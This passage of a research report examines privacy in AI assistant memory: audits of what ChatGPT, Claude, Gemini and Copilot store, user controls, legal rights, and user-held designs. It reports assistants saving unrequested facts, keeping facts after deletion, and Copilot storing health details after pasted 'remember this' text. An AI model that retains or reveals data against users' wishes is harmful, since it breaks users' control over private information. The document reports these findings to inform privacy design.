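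AI memory makes the first condition difficult to meet. The model can't use an encrypted note, so the software has to decrypt it and put it into the prompt. The prompt may go into a log, and the answer may go into a new summary. Those copies and the embedding all need the same protection. The method can't recall the message to the psychiatrist's receptionist or change a model already trained on the chat.

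Tronco (2026), in *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN*, reports that a user who forgets the PIN could lose the locked chats for good. But locking a chat only keeps it out of the user's history and search. It doesn't change how OpenAI stores the chat or uses it for training, and it doesn't remove what ChatGPT had already remembered from it.

If the provider holds the key, Ruth must trust that it has destroyed every copy. In September 2026 Meta announced a version of Muse, planned for later in the year, that would encrypt a person's whole virtual computer, including conversations, with a key that only the user holds. Ruth could then destroy the key herself. But because that one key would cover everything, destroying it to delete the note about her depression would also delete the note about her penicillin allergy. To delete only one of them this way, the software would need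 a separate key for each note.

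## What users can see and change, and how many do

Ruth can delete a fact only if she knows her assistant has stored it. The companies all give users some way to check, but what they show ranges from every stored note to a summary the assistant writes on request.

### The controls at the end of 2026

Memory is on by default in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Microsoft's Copilot, according to *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), an audit of how assistants handle memory. The table compares personal accounts on four of them. Its sources are OpenAI's and Microsoft's help pages, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*.

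| Assistant | What the user can read | How the user can change it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A summary that may omit details; in the older version, a list of saved items | Correct the summary, or edit and delete items |
| Claude | A list of topics, each a short file | Edit or delete each file |
| Gemini | The facts the user asked it to save | Edit or delete each fact |
| Copilot | A summary, given in reply to "What do you know about me?" | Tell Copilot to remember or forget something |

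In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user objects to the company's change from a list to a summary. The user says they relied on the list to configure ChatGPT precisely, which is harder to do with a summary that the software keeps rewriting.

The companies also treat sensitive facts differently. OpenAI warns that memory can include sensitive facts the user shares, while Microsoft says Copilot does not remember demographic or other sensitive data. Claude leaves out health, religion, politics and similar topics unless the user turns on a setting, and it never saves government ID numbers, criminal history or immigration status.

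Claude's default would probably keep out Ruth's penicillin allergy along with her depression, like OpenAI's 2024 rule on health details. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives a gluten allergy as its example of a reason to turn the setting on. One switch covers every sensitive topic, so turning it on for the allergy also lets in the depression. But Claude shows a notice each time it saves a sensitive detail, so Ruth could delete the entry straight away.

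A temporary chat adds nothing to memory, but it may still use what is already there. Before the conversation starts, ChatGPT asks the user to choose whether it should. Gemini has a separate switch that turns off personalisation for one chat. The switch is easy to misread because, according to Google, Gemini can still use that chat to personalise a later one. A user who wants to keep a chat out of memory needs a temporary chat instead.

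Projects separate one part of a user's life from another. In January 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate space for health within ChatGPT. It can use context from ordinary chats, but those chats can't draw on its memories. This comes close to an instruction that Joshi (2025), in *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*, wanted users to be able to give: "Only remember health conversations when I explicitly ask for health advice."

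People may also want to turn off a memory temporarily. A participant in *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), a study of people who built their own supportive chatbots, asked for a way to block certain conversations and reactivate them later. Claude lets users pause its whole memory but not just one topic, and ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" doesn't fully block a topic.

### What assistants save without being asked

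An OpenAI help page describes saved memories as details users explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, but records from real accounts show that users seldom ask it to remember anything.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly from Europe and the United States, who had obtained their data under EU law and donated it. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memories about 65 of them. Only 84 of these memories (4%) came from a message containing a request such as "remember" or "note that". ChatGPT saved the other 96% without such a request, but the true share of unrequested memories is probably a little lower, because a search for such words misses requests phrased in other ways.

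The researchers had GPT-4o label the contents of the memories. It found personal data in 28% of them and especially protected data, such as health or religion, in 7%. More than half of participants (54%) had at least one memory containing especially protected data. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the labels and agreed with GPT-4o only 74% of the time.

GPT-4o also found psychological information in 52% of the memories. Some of it was intimate, such as a fear of failure over career decisions, but nearly three quarters of these memories recorded a "desire", a category that includes ordinary preferences, so "prefers aisle seats" would probably count. GPT-4o rated 77% of all the memories as stated or paraphrased from what the user said, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes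 Nirvana.

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found nearly the same share of unrequested memories, 95%, among 7,051 entries from 766 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They classed 41% of the entries as health information, but most of those gave details such as age or occupation. More than half of the health entries must have received the lowest privacy-risk score, since 5,760 of all 7,051 entries did. Only 135 entries, about 2% of the total, concerned stigmatised conditions such as mental illness or drug use.

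Zaman and Hoque argue that memory turns a passing complaint into a lasting trait, for example by recording that someone "experiences a persistent dry cough". In their risk scores, 3.6% of memories and 3.6% of chats fell into the two highest categories, so the scores don't show that memories are more sensitive. The main difference is that ChatGPT can bring a memory into conversations about other subjects.

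Both studies cover the older list of saved items. Dreaming needs no cue, so explicit requests probably account for an even smaller share of the newer profiles.

### How many people use the controls

The companies don't say on their help pages how many people open the memory settings, correct an entry or switch memory off, and no independent study appears to have measured this. The donated records provide only indirect evidence. Of the 80 people whom Dash and colleagues studied, 25 had asked ChatGPT to remember something at least once. In Zaman and Hoque's study, 291 of 1,057 users had no memory entries. Some may have turned memory off, and others may never have said anything that ChatGPT saved.

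Research on other choices suggests that most people keep whatever setting they are given. In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea reported on a large American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. Participation was 86% among employees enrolled this way and 49% among comparable employees who had to sign up. The gap may be smaller for assistant memory, since switching it off takes a few taps. Anthropic could measure the effect directly, because it has general memory on by default and memory for sensitive topics off by default.

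Some people don't look for the controls because they misunderstand what memory does. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, about ChatGPT's memory. Some thought it lasted for only one conversation, and others thought their chats went straight into the model's training. A third group described software that summarises conversations and picks out points to keep, which is roughly right. Several admitted they didn't know, and one participant who worked in AI research had never used the feature.

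These mistakes affect what people do. Someone who believes that a new chat starts from nothing has no reason to open a memory page, and may type things that they would otherwise leave out. Someone who believes that every chat trains the model may withhold useful information, such as an allergy. The sample was small, young and mostly well educated, so it can't show how common each belief is. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a British study in which adults similarly had trouble understanding privacy features and their effects.

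### Whether seeing a memory means controlling it

Early in 2026, OpenAI told users, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". A reasonable argument for this claim is that people can understand memory far more easily than model weights or training data, as Joshi of the Center for Democracy and Technology points out. A user can read "allergic to penicillin", check whether it is right and decide whether to keep it, but can't do the same with the billions of numbers in a model's weights.

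But the argument holds only for the part of memory that users can read, and Jarin and colleagues measured its size. In June and July 2026 they chatted with five assistants as two invented users, mentioning up to 83 kinds of personal fact without asking the assistants to remember them. They then looked at the memory page, asked general questions such as "what do you remember about me", and asked about each fact separately. The table, which includes the companion chatbot Replika, shows how many of the 83 each method revealed.

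| Assistant | Memory page | General question | Specific questions | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 26 | 59 | 67 |
| Gemini | 0 | 14 | 25 | 28 |
| Copilot | 0 | 15 | 29 | 33 |
| Claude | 21 | 5 | 21 | 26 |
| Replika | 32 | 35 | 40 | 49 |

ChatGPT's memory page showed about half of what the researchers could find. Claude came closest to showing everything, although its page left out five facts that it revealed in conversation. Microsoft tells users to ask Copilot what it knows about them, both to see its memory and to check that a deletion has worked, but a general question of that sort brought out fewer than half of the facts.

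The researchers gave their invented users unusual details, so lucky guesses are unlikely to explain much of the gap. There were only two such users, so the exact counts could easily change, and the products could change too. OpenAI states that its summary is incomplete. Even so, a user who finds nothing about depression in an incomplete summary may wrongly conclude that there is nothing to delete. All five assistants still revealed some facts after everything was deleted.

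In another part of the audit, the researchers pasted in text containing phrases such as "remember this", as a forwarded email might. The number of facts they could find in Copilot rose from 33 to 54. The new ones included health and financial details, despite Microsoft's statement about sensitive data.

Control also depends on whether the assistant follows what it has stored. Joshi repeatedly told ChatGPT to ask its questions one at a time. The preference appeared in the list of memories, but ChatGPT still did not follow it reliably.

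Users would also need to know where a memory came from to judge it and remove its source. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that public controls usually only let users edit memories or switch memory off, and rarely show how the software derived a memory. ChatGPT can now list sources under an answer, such as an old chat or an email, though OpenAI warns that the list may not be complete. Memory is therefore easier to inspect than training data, but that is a low standard, and only Claude's page came close to giving users a complete view of its memory.

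### Taking a memory to another assistant

*Which AI assistant?* (Vonk, 2026) notes that an assistant that knows a user well is harder to leave. Companies that want to attract their rivals' users have a reason to make switching easier. Anthropic has an experimental feature for importing and exporting Claude's memory, and Meta lets people download their Meta AI information.

Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes two methods. In the simpler one, the user copies a prompt from Gemini into the old assistant. The assistant writes out what it remembers, and the user pastes the reply into Gemini. The reply probably omits a good deal. When Jarin and colleagues asked ChatGPT a general question about its memory, it gave 26 of the 67 facts they eventually found. Google's prompt may retrieve more, but Ruth should still check that her allergy was transferred.

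The old assistant's reply also carries over its interpretations. In Google's demonstration, the old assistant describes the pasted text as "a durable synthesis" of one person's memories. Gaertner (2026) objects in *A Durable Synthesis of You* that the person never wrote this text, which software assembled from asides in months of chats.

The other method is to upload the complete chat history, which keeps the original words. Google then uses the imported chats to improve its services, including by training its models. The old provider keeps its own copy until the user deletes it. Google's help page lists importing as unavailable in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, but Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* presents the feature to British users, so the page may be out of date on that point.

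### Rights in Europe and California

The GDPR lets people in the EU get a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, correct errors in it, have it deleted in many circumstances and transfer some of it to another company. The company normally has one month to respond.

Personal data means any information that relates to an identifiable person. Everything in Ruth's memory profile therefore counts, including the aisle seat, and the 28% that GPT-4o found in the donated memories is much too low under this definition. Opinions can count too. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's script were the candidate's personal data. Ruth would likewise have the right to see and challenge a note that she "seems anxious about her health", even if she never said it.

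The right to take data elsewhere is narrower because it applies only to data the person has provided, and European regulators' guidance excludes what a company has inferred from it. Ruth could demand her chats in a reusable format, but the company could refuse to include its inferences about her. She would have to request those under the right of access and transfer them by hand.

California's privacy law expressly counts an inference as personal information when a company draws it to build a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics or attitudes. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people who ask what a company knows about them are entitled to its internally generated inferences, but not to the trade secrets behind them. The right to deletion is worded more narrowly, covering information that a business collected from the consumer, so a company could argue that it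 doesn't cover the company's own inferences.

Regulators have so far paid more attention to chatbots in general than to their memory. In 2025 the Italian data protection authority fined Replika's developer €5 million, partly for processing users' data without a valid legal basis. That September, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and how they use or share personal information from conversations. The order sought evidence and made no finding against the companies.

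Jarin and colleagues want regulators to require companies to disclose everything about a user that can influence an assistant's later behaviour. Such a rule would close the gap between what the memory page shows and what the company stores. It would also settle whether a summary is enough when users ask for their data.

### When the memory belongs to an employer

An assistant sometimes acts on behalf of the user's employer. The user then shares control of the memory with people who may have reasons to read it.

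In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for workplaces, memory is on by default. Microsoft stores it in a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox, where administrators can search, export and delete it. They can also see temporary chats in the same way as ordinary ones. If an employee asks Copilot how to tell her manager about her depression, using a temporary chat would keep the subject out of Copilot's memory, but administrators could still see the conversation.

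An employer's administrators can switch Copilot's memory off for everyone or for particular employees, but they can't block only memories about health. If a company deletes its Copilot chats after three months, memories made from those chats remain. Microsoft's audit log doesn't record changes to memory, so an investigator who found a damaging note couldn't tell from the log when Copilot wrote it.

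Anthropic leaves memory off by default for organisations, and each employee must separately agree before Claude saves sensitive topics. Anthropic says an organisation's owners can't view an employee's individual memories. However, the same help page lists memory entries and incognito chats among the data administrators can export, so employees should assume their employer can obtain both.

In Europe, an employer can rarely rely on an employee's consent to process personal data, because the employee depends on the employer for a salary and is not in a good position to refuse. The employer needs another legal ground, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the employee's interests. An employer can make that case more easily for an assistant that remembers a preferred report format than for one that remembers a diagnosis.

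### People who never used the assistant

Memory also holds facts about people who have no account. Claude remembers the people in a user's work and life, such as, in Anthropic's example, a manager and how she likes her updates. Meta promotes Muse as able to remember friends' dietary restrictions before it sends dinner invitations, and such restrictions can reveal an illness or a religion.

Suppose Ruth tells Muse that her friend Tom has coeliac disease. Remembering this could help Muse keep her from serving him food that makes him ill, and a considerate host would remember it anyway. But Tom doesn't know that Meta has this information, and Ruth's settings give him no way to correct or delete it.

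European law exempts Ruth, because she is acting in her private life, but not the company that processes the data for her. In principle, Tom could ask Meta what it holds about him, but Meta might be unable to tell which of the many Toms its users mention he is. Showing him the note could also disclose Ruth's private conversation.

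## Designs in which the user holds the memory

All the controls described so far require Ruth to trust the company that holds her record. User-held memory requires less trust, because the software stores or encrypts the notes so that the provider can't read them without Ruth's device or key.

Developers can let the user hold the memory in several ways. To compare them, suppose Ruth asks, "I have an abscess. Which antibiotic will my dentist probably give me?" Her notes list her penicillin allergy, her past depression and her preference for aisle seats.

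| Design | Where the notes are | What leaves her device | Who can read what leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and model on the device | Her phone or computer | Nothing | Nobody |
| Notes on the device, remote model | Her phone or computer | The question and the allergy note | The model's provider |
| Masking | The provider's servers, with private details replaced by labels | The question and any new notes, with labels | The provider, except for the replaced details |
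| Personal data store | A store she controls, often on a rented server | Whatever she allows this assistant to see | The assistant's provider |
| Protected hardware | A server or her device, encrypted with her key | The question and notes, encrypted | The program inside the protected hardware, unless someone breaks in |

### Notes and model on the same device

In the most private design, Ruth's phone searches the notes stored on it, adds the allergy to her question and runs a model that suggests an alternative to penicillin. No AI provider receives any of this, so a breach or court order at one can't expose her notes. Anyone who can unlock the phone can still read them, and so can a cloud backup service if the phone sends it an unencrypted copy.

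To run on a phone, the model has to be small. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 4 billion weights takes up 2 gigabytes, which fits in the working memory of a recent phone. Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights, would need 500 gigabytes.

Storage can also be limited. *From Volume to Value* (2026) argues that a device can't store a record of everything its user does, and presents a system that keeps only data relevant to the user's preferences, with instructions for using it. Plain text is rarely the problem, since the 1.5 million tokens in the longer version of LongMemEval take up only about 6 megabytes. Photos, recordings and embeddings take up far more. A filter built around preferences would surely keep Ruth's preference for an aisle seat, but its designers would need to check that it also keeps the record of her allergy, which isn't a preference.

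Most tests of memory don't reproduce these conditions. *MemArena* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that run entirely on a device, points out that a cloud model with a million-token context window doesn't help if the aim is to avoid uploading anything. It also gives each assistant only the conversations its own user took part in or witnessed, whereas earlier tests supply one transcript covering everybody.

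### Sending only the relevant notes

A remote model can answer harder questions than one on a phone. In this design, Ruth's phone still stores and searches the notes, but it sends the question and the allergy note to a company's model. The company can read both, but it doesn't receive the notes about depression and aisle seats, so it can't leak them or use them in the wrong place. An agent such as OpenClaw works roughly like this when it keeps its files on the user's computer and calls a remote model.

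The search has to run on the device too. If the phone uses an outside service to turn every note into an embedding, that service reads the whole store.

*MobileMem* (2026) proposes a version for phones in which each app keeps its own detailed history and the phone keeps only long-term preferences and habits. When the assistant needs details, it requests them from the app through a standard protocol. Users choose which apps may contribute, and each app decides what is safe to reveal. A pharmacy app could disclose Ruth's allergy without revealing her list of prescriptions. But the pharmacy would still hold that list, so Ruth would control only part of the assistant's memory of her.

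Sending only a few notes with each question limits what the provider learns from one question more than what it learns over a year. If Ruth had 200 notes and her phone sent three at random with each question, the provider would have received about 78% of them after 100 questions. Real questions draw on the same few notes repeatedly, so the share would grow more slowly, but a provider that keeps its logs could still collect much of what she has stored. Deleting a note from the phone would not remove the provider's copies.

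### Replacing private details before they leave

Masking software hides particular words before a message leaves the user's device. *MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a small model on the device finds private details and replaces each with a label for its type, such as EMAIL_1. The device keeps a table matching labels to details. The remote assistant stores and reasons about the labelled text, and the device puts the real words back into the answer.

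Suppose Ruth writes, "Draft an email to my dentist, Dr Okafor, about my penicillin allergy." The provider might receive "Draft an email to my dentist, NAME_1, about my ALLERGY_1." It can write a good email with those labels, and Ruth's phone then replaces them with the real details.

Her question about the abscess is harder, because a model that sees only ALLERGY_1 in place of the allergy's name can't work out that amoxicillin is dangerous for her. Masking works better when the model only has to pass a detail along than when it has to reason about it.

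Users can choose how much to mask. The system sorts details into four levels:

1. general preferences, which it never masks
2. details that identify someone, such as names and addresses
3. details that could cause serious harm, such as health and financial records
4. passwords and other secrets that give immediate access to something

Ruth's aisle seat belongs to the first level, but her allergy and her depression belong to the third. If she unmasks that level to get a safe answer about antibiotics, she also unmasks her depression.

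The researchers measured the loss in accuracy by attaching three existing memory systems to GPT-4.1 and asking questions about invented users. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the software masked levels 2 to 4.

| Memory system | No masking | Details blanked out | Labels without types | Labels with types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 65.4 | 38.7 | 58.7 | 64.1 |
| Mem0 | 68.6 | 26.8 | 63.9 | 67.9 |
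| Memobase | 38.6 | 21.6 | 33.9 | 37.9 |

Across this test and a second one, labels with types lowered scores by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points. The comparison with blanking slightly favors this method, because blanked details never return to the answer, so any question that asks for one is marked wrong. Labels without types are a fairer comparison, and they lowered scores by 2.7 to 8.7 points.

The gain in privacy is less certain. Chen and colleagues define the risk as an attacker's chance of recovering any private detail, but they estimate it by checking how well the model finds such details. On their benchmark, which is unusually dense with private information, the best version scored 87% for recall, the share of details found. It scored 95% on the second test, which they consider closer to ordinary conversation. Users in that test mentioned about 119 private details each, so up to six per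 person could have been sent unmasked. Partly correct matches lower the score, so the number missed completely may be smaller.

Labels can also reveal information to the provider, such as the fact that Ruth has an allergy. Unmasked remarks that seem harmless can still reveal a diagnosis when combined, as in the lithium example.

### A store that grants limited access

Ruth might use one assistant at home and another for travel. With a personal data store, she could keep a single set of notes and let each assistant see part of it. She also wouldn't have to export memories whenever she switches.

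Solid, a project started by World Wide Web inventor Tim Berners-Lee, lets people keep their data in "pods" and grant or withdraw an app's access. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a workshop held with the Gates Foundation, Mozilla and Amazon's cloud business, explains that pods have not spread widely because running one's own pod is a chore, few apps support them, and it is hard to express in ordinary language what an app may see.

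The report proposes a successor, the Human Context Protocol. Ruth's question would pass through it like this:

1. Her health assistant asks the store for facts relevant to an antibiotic and presents a token that proves its permission.
2. An authorisation service checks that the permission covers allergies and is still valid.
3. A component called the context router selects the allergy note and removes anything unrelated.
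4. The store records who read what, and when.
5. The assistant's provider puts the note into the prompt, and its model answers.

The provider can read the allergy at the last step. The company hosting the store may be able to read everything, unless Ruth encrypts it or runs the store herself. The context router could also leak her notes. Stanford HAI notes that most existing memory systems use remote models to summarise, filter and retrieve notes, so an outside company may see the whole collection before the router decides what to withhold. Its report recommends running the router on the device or somewhere else the user controls.

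The protocol would separate users' stated facts from models' guesses and record the source of each entry. That should make errors easier to trace, but it would not prevent them. For example, the report's sample vaccination record is marked as confirmed and was last updated in February 2026, but it lists a flu vaccination in October 2026.

So far this is only a proposal, and the workshop report includes no trial of whether people would manage their permissions well. The access log would show Ruth which assistant read about her allergy, but not what the assistant's company did with the information afterwards. Withdrawing permission would only prevent future access.

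*Data Portability Revisited* (2026) describes a different arrangement, in which users install apps inside their own private data environment, so the apps can work on the data without taking it away. For an AI assistant, the environment must be powerful enough to run the model.

### Memory opened inside protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that the computer's owner and operating system are not supposed to be able to inspect. This lets a company run a large model on its own servers while, in principle, being unable to read the user's notes. The company may also prefer this arrangement because a model on the user's phone would be much easier to copy. A paper by Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs treats protecting the model as a second aim alongside protecting the data.

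*Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) describes the steps. Ruth's device and the protected program first agree on a temporary secret key. The hardware then provides an attestation, a signed statement that it is a genuine chip running in protected mode. If the signature is valid, her device encrypts the question and the allergy note and sends them. The server's operator handles only encrypted text. The protected program decrypts it for the model and sends back the answer encrypted. This adds little delay, whereas other privacy methods either make answers worse or are thousands of times slower.

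Confer, a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the messaging app Signal, already works this way. According to heise online's *Confer*, a user registers with a passkey, which a fingerprint, face scan or PIN can protect. The device derives further keys from it, and they never leave the device. People with enough technical knowledge can check the code on the server, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal's founder is building a private chatbot*, but most users will have to rely on somebody else's check.

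Larger companies are moving in the same direction. Meta built protected processing for AI features in WhatsApp and promises that it will be optional and that people can keep sensitive chats out of it (*Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp*, 2025). In October 2026 Brave, a browser company, introduced protected processing for one model in its assistant Leo (K, *Brave adds end-to-end encryption for Leo AI chats*, 2026). Brave also sends requests through a relay, so that no single party sees both the user's internet address and the request.

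Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) comes closest to the memory Ruth needs. It describes a persistent store that protects a user's data across devices. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) described the store in September as a planned feature.

Protected hardware has a record of being broken. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They recorded the encrypted traffic between a server's processor and its memory chips, using a device that cost under $1,000 to build from ordinary parts, according to The Hacker News' *New TEE.fail side-channel attack* (2025). The attack works because Intel and AMD chips encrypt memory so that the same data written to the same place always produces the same encrypted text.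 An attacker can therefore recognise repeated values and work back to a secret key.

According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, this hardware is meant to keep data private even when an attacker has full control of the rest of the machine. The attack breaks that privacy on a server, and the researchers also extracted the keys that sign attestations. With those keys, they ran AI programs on Nvidia chips with no protection while still passing the attestation check. A user's phone could then encrypt everything correctly and still send it to a machine whose owner can read it.

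SecurityWeek points out that the attack requires physical access to the server. This rules out strangers on the internet, but not the provider or the data centre's staff, whom this design is supposed to keep out. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix.

One response, proposed in *Proof of Cloud* (2025), is to assure users that a protected program runs in a data centre, where physical access is easier to control. This helps against an attacker with a server at home, but less against the company that owns the data centre. Some attacks also need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan, a generation of server chips from 2021.

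Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, object to relying on protected hardware for private messages. End-to-end encryption relies on mathematics, and the company carrying the message never has the key, whereas protected hardware keeps the key inside a machine the company holds. Using this hardware is still much better than sending the provider plain text, because reading the messages would take a deliberate and fairly skilled attack rather than a search of the logs.

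### What happens to the part that leaves

In practice, a remote model can use a user's notes only if it receives them in readable form. Even if Ruth holds the only copy of her notes, once her phone sends her allergy to an ordinary provider, the provider can log it, train on it or hand it to a court. Cryptographic methods can compute on data without decrypting it, but they are far too slow for conversation with a large language model.

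Only a local model avoids the problem entirely. Masking reduces it by hiding particular words, but only if the software finds them and the model can answer without them. Protected hardware lets the model process all the text while hiding it from the people who run the model. The hardware guarantees only that the approved program is running, so that program must discard the prompt after answering.

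Selective release and personal data stores reduce how much data the provider gets, but they don't control what the provider does with it. For that, Ruth depends on a contract, the provider's policy or the law. A developer can combine the designs so that each covers some of the failures of the others. For example, an app could select which notes to send while they are still on Ruth's phone, mask the names in them and send the result to protected hardware.

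None of these designs controls what an agent tells other people. An agent running on Ruth's own computer can still mention her depression in an email to the dentist.

### Patients who carried their own notes

No trial seems to have compared user-held assistant memory with the ordinary kind over months of use. The nearest evidence comes from medicine, where some patients have carried their own records for decades.

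Cochrane's *Giving women their own case notes to carry during pregnancy* covers four randomised trials with 1,176 women. Women who carried their notes were 56% more likely to feel in control, and more of them wanted to carry their notes again in another pregnancy. Their notes were also more often available when they came to hospital. There was no clear difference in satisfaction, smoking, miscarriage or newborn deaths, but the trials were too small to rule out differences.

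The risk of notes being lost or left at home was an estimated 62% lower among women who carried them, based on the two trials that measured it. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 96% lower to almost four times as high, so this is very weak evidence.

One unfavourable finding was that women with their own notes had more caesareans in one trial and more operative deliveries in another. The caesarean figure appears to come from a trial in Mongolia of a handbook for mothers. *Effectiveness of home-based records on maternal, newborn and child health outcomes* (Magwood, Kpadé and colleagues, 2019) reports that women with the handbook there were also more likely to have complications identified. Finding more complications could lead to more caesareans, so the increase is not necessarily a harm.

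Magwood and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of records kept at home. Handbooks in Mongolia and Indonesia roughly doubled the odds that a woman attended at least six antenatal appointments. There was no detectable effect on newborns' health.

The clearest gain was in vaccination. In two trials in Pakistan with about 3,000 children, a redesigned card more than doubled the odds that a child completed a course of three doses. The new card showed the date of the next appointment in very large print, and some mothers also had a short talk about vaccination. Because the comparison group had a card too, the trials show the value of a good reminder but don't test whether holding the record helps.

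Results for long-term illness are poorer. *Rapid progress or lengthy process?* describes two randomised trials of paper records held by people with mental illness. Neither found an effect on symptoms or satisfaction, and in one, patients and staff seldom used the record. *Patient and service-related barriers and facitators to the acceptance and use* describes a review of 14 studies covering conditions such as diabetes, cancer and stroke. It found little evidence of benefit, and in two studies busy staff resisted the extra work. Most of the studies lasted only three to six months, which may have been too short.

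Putting health records online doesn't guarantee better results. In *Why Didn't it Work?*, Lau, Arguel and colleagues (2015) tested a website where adults with asthma could manage their own health information, and found it ineffective.

Patients can be reliable keepers of their own medical records. *Retention of patient-held medical records for chronic diseases in Mozambique* found that most patients in a poor urban area kept theirs, and kept them in good condition. Magwood and colleagues cite research showing that women misplace their notes no more often than hospitals do. Clinicians in *Exploring Factors Affecting Health Care Providers' Behaviors for Maintaining Continuity of Care*, a study in the Indian state of Kerala, said patients might still leave their records at home. They also said some clinics ran out of booklets and asked patients to buy a notebook.

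An assistant avoids some of these failures because software can easily open the notes every time. But an AI company can still cause the same problem as the busy clinician by never connecting its assistant to the user's store, which is roughly what happened to Solid.

### Risks that move to the user

If Ruth's notes are stored only on her phone and it falls into a lake, she loses them. She can keep an encrypted backup, but then she has to keep the key somewhere else. If she gives a company a copy of the key, the company, or anyone who can force it to cooperate, may be able to open the backup.

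Secret sharing, a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979, avoids giving the whole key to anyone. Treat the key as a number k, choose a random number a, and draw the line

f(x) = k + ax.

Ruth gives f(1) to her sister, f(2) to a friend and f(3) to her lawyer. Any two points fix the line and so reveal k, while one point alone is useless. (Real systems use a special arithmetic that makes this exact.) If each person has a 10% chance of losing their number, independently of the others, Ruth loses the key only when at least two of them do:

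3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

With a single copy of the key, the chance would be 10%. In exchange, any two of the three could open her notes together without telling her.

Memory is harder to protect from people close to the user. *What should AI forget?* (2026) lists friends and others who get into someone's AI account among the threats to consider when designing a memory system. A partner who knows Ruth's PIN can read the notes on her phone as easily as she can, however strong the provider's security is. A separate lock on sensitive notes would stop casual snooping, but not a partner who threatens her until she opens it. Someone in that position may be safer if the assistant never stores the sensitive information.

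The police can also seek the data from the user. In the UK, a person who refuses a lawful order to hand over an encryption key can go to prison for up to two years, or longer in some cases. American courts disagree about when the police can force someone to unlock a phone. Still, investigators can serve a warrant on a provider without the user knowing, whereas Ruth would notice a demand for the phone that holds her assistant's memory and could ask a lawyer to contest it.

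Malware on the phone can wait until the software decrypts the notes and then copy them. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) describes Google's answer, a sealed vault on the phone that keeps personal data isolated even if an attacker takes over the whole operating system. The vault may not help if the malware can operate the assistant as Ruth does and ask what it remembers. Even then, an attacker who breaks into one phone gets only one person's notes, whereas the intruder who copied Vastaamo's database got the records of about 33,000 people.

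The main drawback of keeping everything local is that the models are weaker. In the MemPrivacy tests, the smallest general model, with 0.6 billion weights, scored only 26 out of 100 for finding private details, against 78 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. After training for that one task, the same small model scored 85. A phone could do narrow jobs well, such as choosing or masking notes, and leave difficult questions to a remote model. Stanford HAI recommends this division, with the user's explicit permission whenever the phone passes something on. Chen and colleagues report speeds from a data-centre chip, so the same work would probably take longer on a phone.

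Users who hold their own memory also need skill and money. They have to buy a capable device, make backups and decide what each assistant may see. Stanford HAI warns that systems requiring people to keep adding information deliberately won't spread widely. Magwood and colleagues found that mothers who read less well needed personal guidance to benefit from their records. *Revisiting the use and effectiveness of patient-held records in rural Malawi* (Taylor and Kazembe, 2025) reports concerns about literacy and privacy even with a much simpler technology, a paper booklet called a health passport.

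Manufacturers could do most of this work by building protection into every phone. Google manages its Android vault centrally, so Ruth wouldn't have to set anything up. But she would have to trust Google to write the software honestly and keep it secure through every update.

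## How to decide what to keep and for how long

Where Ruth keeps a note affects how likely it is to leak, but she still has to decide whether the note is worth keeping at all. A simple rule compares what a stored fact gains her in a year with what it can be expected to cost her. She should keep it while

p × b > r × L.

Here p is the number of times a year the assistant needs the fact, and b is the benefit each time of remembering it rather than asking her again. The yearly chance that the fact reaches someone it was not meant for is r, and L is her loss if it does.

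The table applies the rule to Ruth's three facts. All the numbers are invented, including the 1% risk for anything her provider stores. One unit is the bother of answering one simple question.

| Fact and who holds it | Yearly gain (p × b) | Yearly cost (r × L) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle seat, provider | 6 × 1 = 6 | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | Keep |
| Penicillin allergy, provider | 0.5 × 50 = 25 | 0.01 × 200 = 2 | Keep |
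| Past depression, provider | 0.05 × 40 = 2 | 0.01 × 5,000 = 50 | Don't keep |
| Past depression, Ruth herself | 0.05 × 40 = 2 | 0.0002 × 5,000 = 1 | Keep |

### What goes into the numbers

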